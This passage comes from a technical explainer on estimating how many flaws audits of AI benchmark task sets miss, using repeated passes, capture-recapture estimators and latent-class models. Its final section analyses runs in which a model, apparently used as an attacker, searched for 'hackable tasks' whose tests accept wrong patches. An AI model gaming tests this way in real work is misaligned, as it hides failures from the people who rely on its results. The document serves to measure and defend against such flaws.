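Three passes are best, and they save 29% of the time that single passes would take. The developer can find the best number of passes without a table by adding passes as long as the next one adds more sensitivity per minute than the average so far. The third pass adds 14.4 percentage points in one minute, above the average of 10.7 points a minute for the first two. The fourth adds only 8.6 points, below the average of 11.2 for the first three.

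A weaker auditor should make more passes. If each pass catches 10% of flaws and the costs are the same, the best number is eight. If set-up costs nothing, the best number is one for any auditor.

The same reasoning applies to a choice between one model and several. In the BIXBench test, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 12 cents a task and all five models together cost about 29 cents. If exact recall is used as the sensitivity, 95% power at a 1% flaw rate would take 552 tasks with Opus alone, for $66, or 358 tasks with all five models, for $103. If preparing each task costs more than about 19 cents, the five models become cheaper because they need fewer tasks. But they also report 7.7 findings per task, compared with 1.3 for Opus, so checking the findings could cost more than the smaller sample saves.

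### Small collections and shared misses

In a small collection, the auditor may run out of unread tasks. An auditor with 50% sensitivity who reads all 100 tasks in a collection with three flawed ones has 87.5% power, and can raise it only by rereading tasks. If the passes are independent, rereading 53 tasks raises the power to 95%, and rereading all 100 raises it to 98.4%. The auditor should still read every task once before rereading any, unless setting up each task takes a lot of time or money, because a task that has passed one inspection is less likely to be flawed than an unread one.

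A developer who wants to remove as many flaws as possible faces the same limit. Once the auditor has read the whole collection, only more passes or a better auditor can find the remaining flaws.

Repeated passes help less when they miss the same flaws. Suppose the earlier auditor, with a sensitivity of 40% and a four-minute set-up, has an 80% chance of catching each flaw in one half of the set on each pass and never catches those in the other half. One pass finds 40% of the flaws, two find 48% and three find 49.6%, and no number of passes can find more than half. One pass and two passes now give the same sensitivity per minute, and three give less.

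An auditor who can recognise only half the kinds of flaw will miss the other half both on repeated passes and in fresh tasks. A second auditor who can recognise that other half helps more than extra passes or extra tasks. The same is true for flaws in code that many tasks share.

### Estimating missed flaws from overlap

When two auditors inspect the same tasks, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed, without any need for planted flaws. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

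If the first auditor finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose one auditor finds 30 flaws, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24/18, or 40. Together the auditors found 36 different flaws, so about four remain undetected. The first auditor found 18 of the second's 24 flaws, for an estimated sensitivity of 75%, and the second found 18 of the first's 30, or 60%.

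This is Mills's formula for planted errors, with the first auditor's findings in place of the planted errors. Basin made this change in 1973 by using two testers, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001).

False alarms have to be removed first, because they lengthen both lists. If each auditor in the example also reported ten false alarms that the other didn't, the estimate would rise from 40 to about 76 (40 × 34/18).

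The estimate also assumes that the auditors work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some flaws are easier, both auditors will tend to find those, and their lists will overlap too much. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each auditor catches 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 50 flaws, and about 41 are on both lists. The estimated total is then 50 × 50/41, or about 61, rather than 100, and each auditor's estimated sensitivity is 82% rather than 50%. Auditors who specialise in different flaws cause the opposite error, because their lists overlap too little.

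In the BIXBench results, the models matched 20 of the experts' 24 issues and reported the five possible extra ones mentioned earlier. If all five are real and none of the models' other unmatched reports are, a rough estimate of the total is 24 × 25/20, or 30 issues, of which the experts and models together found 29. The experts' estimated sensitivity is then 24/30, or 80%. The true total is probably higher and the sensitivity lower, because issues that are obvious to an expert are likely to be easier for a model to find too.

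### How well this worked for software inspectors

Eick and colleagues introduced capture–recapture to software inspection in 1992. They had several inspectors read a design document separately before meeting to discuss it. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought so.

Briand and colleagues ran a harder test, using eight requirements documents that each contained 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had inspected each document. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors, applied six estimators to each team's findings, and compared the estimates with the true number of defects.

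Most of the estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the study's accuracy standard, which required a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers. The best one for teams of three was typically 27% too low. Estimators that allow for some defects being harder to find than others did better with four or more inspectors, but some of these were occasionally far off. One estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number.

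Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife. Its simplest version estimates the number of missed flaws by multiplying the number that exactly one auditor found by (t − 1)/t, where t is the number of auditors. Five of the BIXBench issues were matched by exactly one of the five models, so the estimate is 5 × 4/5, or four missed issues. The true number was known in this case and was also four, though one correct estimate is weak evidence for the method.

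A later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife but that there was too little experience of using it in practice. Padberg (2002) called the existing estimates "far too unreliable". A developer may be able to afford only two auditors, and the method did worst with two. The overlap between their findings is better used as a warning. If it implies that many flaws remain, the true number is probably at least as high, unless the auditors specialise in different flaws, but the developer shouldn't rely on it if it implies that almost none remain.

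### When nobody has checked the flags

The Lincoln–Petersen method works only with confirmed flaws. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate two tests' sensitivities and specificities without knowing who is infected. This is an early example of a latent-class model, in which each person is either infected or healthy, but nobody observes which directly.

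The method needs two populations with different infection rates. For an audit, these could be two collections of tasks with different flaw rates. Both auditors inspect every sampled task, and the developer counts the tasks in each collection flagged by both auditors, only the first, only the second, and neither. Three of these four counts are free to vary once the total is fixed, so two collections provide six pieces of information. There are also six unknowns, which are two flaw rates, two sensitivities and two specificities. One collection would provide only three pieces of information for five unknowns.

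Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a study in a southern US school district and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated infection rates of 2.7% and 71.7% in the two populations, and sensitivities of 96.6% and 96.9% for the two tests. These sensitivities agree well with the results for 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, of whom the tests caught 97.0% and 96.7%, although these patients came from the same sanatorium study.

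According to *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), the method requires two populations, tests with the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and conditionally independent errors. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less plausible for two skin tests, which are more alike, and the same may be true of two language models.

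If two suppliers make similar kinds of mistake, their collections are a better choice for the two populations than a single collection before and after a repair. The repair removes the flaws that auditors find easily, so the auditors' sensitivity to the remaining flaws is likely to be lower.

The results can also look good when the assumptions are false, because estimating six unknowns uses all six pieces of information and leaves none to test the model. If two auditors give the same verdict on every task because they make identical mistakes, the best-fitting estimate is that both are perfect. The calculation also can't distinguish two good auditors from two whose verdicts are always reversed, so the developer has to assume that at least one does better than chance.

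### Three runs by the same attacker

Repeated runs by one auditor also provide overlap. Rajan's three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks. Those 85 findings covered 35 different tasks, of which 29 appeared in at least two runs and six in only one. These totals imply that eight tasks appeared in exactly two runs and 21 in all three.

If every hackable task were equally easy to find, the best fit would be an 80% chance of finding each one in each run. The next table compares the numbers expected at that rate with the actual ones.

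| Runs that found the task | Expected if equally easy | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.3 | 6 |
| Two | 13.4 | 8 |
| Three | 18.3 | 21 |

More tasks were found once or three times, and fewer were found twice, than the equal-chance model predicts. If all tasks were equally easy to find, six or more single finds would occur only about 3% of the time, given the same totals. So some tasks are probably harder for this attacker than others, which makes the model's estimate that the three runs missed an average of only 0.3 tasks too optimistic.

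Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, proposed an estimator for this situation. Let x be the chance that a single run finds a particular task. Three runs all miss the task with probability (1 − x)³, find it once with probability 3x(1 − x)², and find it twice with probability 3x²(1 − x). The value of x can differ from task to task. Whatever its distribution, a standard result called the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets a minimum for the expected number of missed tasks. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the numbers of tasks found once and twice, the estimate of that minimum is

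f₁² / (3f₂).

The estimated minimum number of hackable tasks that every run missed is 36/24, or 1.5, which brings the total to at least 36.5. An average run found 28.3 tasks, so its sensitivity was at most about 78%. For t runs, the minimum number missed is estimated as (t − 1)/t · f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of flaws found by exactly one run and f₂ is the number found by exactly two. Applied to the five models' matches in BIXBench, this method gives a total of at least 22.5 issues. The true number was 24.

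The estimate is rough because it depends on the numbers of tasks found once and found twice, which are both small. If three of the eight tasks found twice had been found only once, the estimated minimum number of missed tasks would be 5.4 instead of 1.5. The simplest jackknife gives a total of 39 hackable tasks and a sensitivity of 73%.

Neither method can detect tasks that this attacker has almost no chance of hacking. All three runs failed on 14 of the 49 tasks. Those 14 might all accept wrong patches that the model would never think of. The runs would then have produced the same counts, but all 49 tasks would be hackable and the average run's sensitivity would be 58%. More runs by the same model would make the 78% estimate more precise but would not show how many of the 14 tasks are flawed. To find that out, the developer would need a different attacker or a person who reads the tests.
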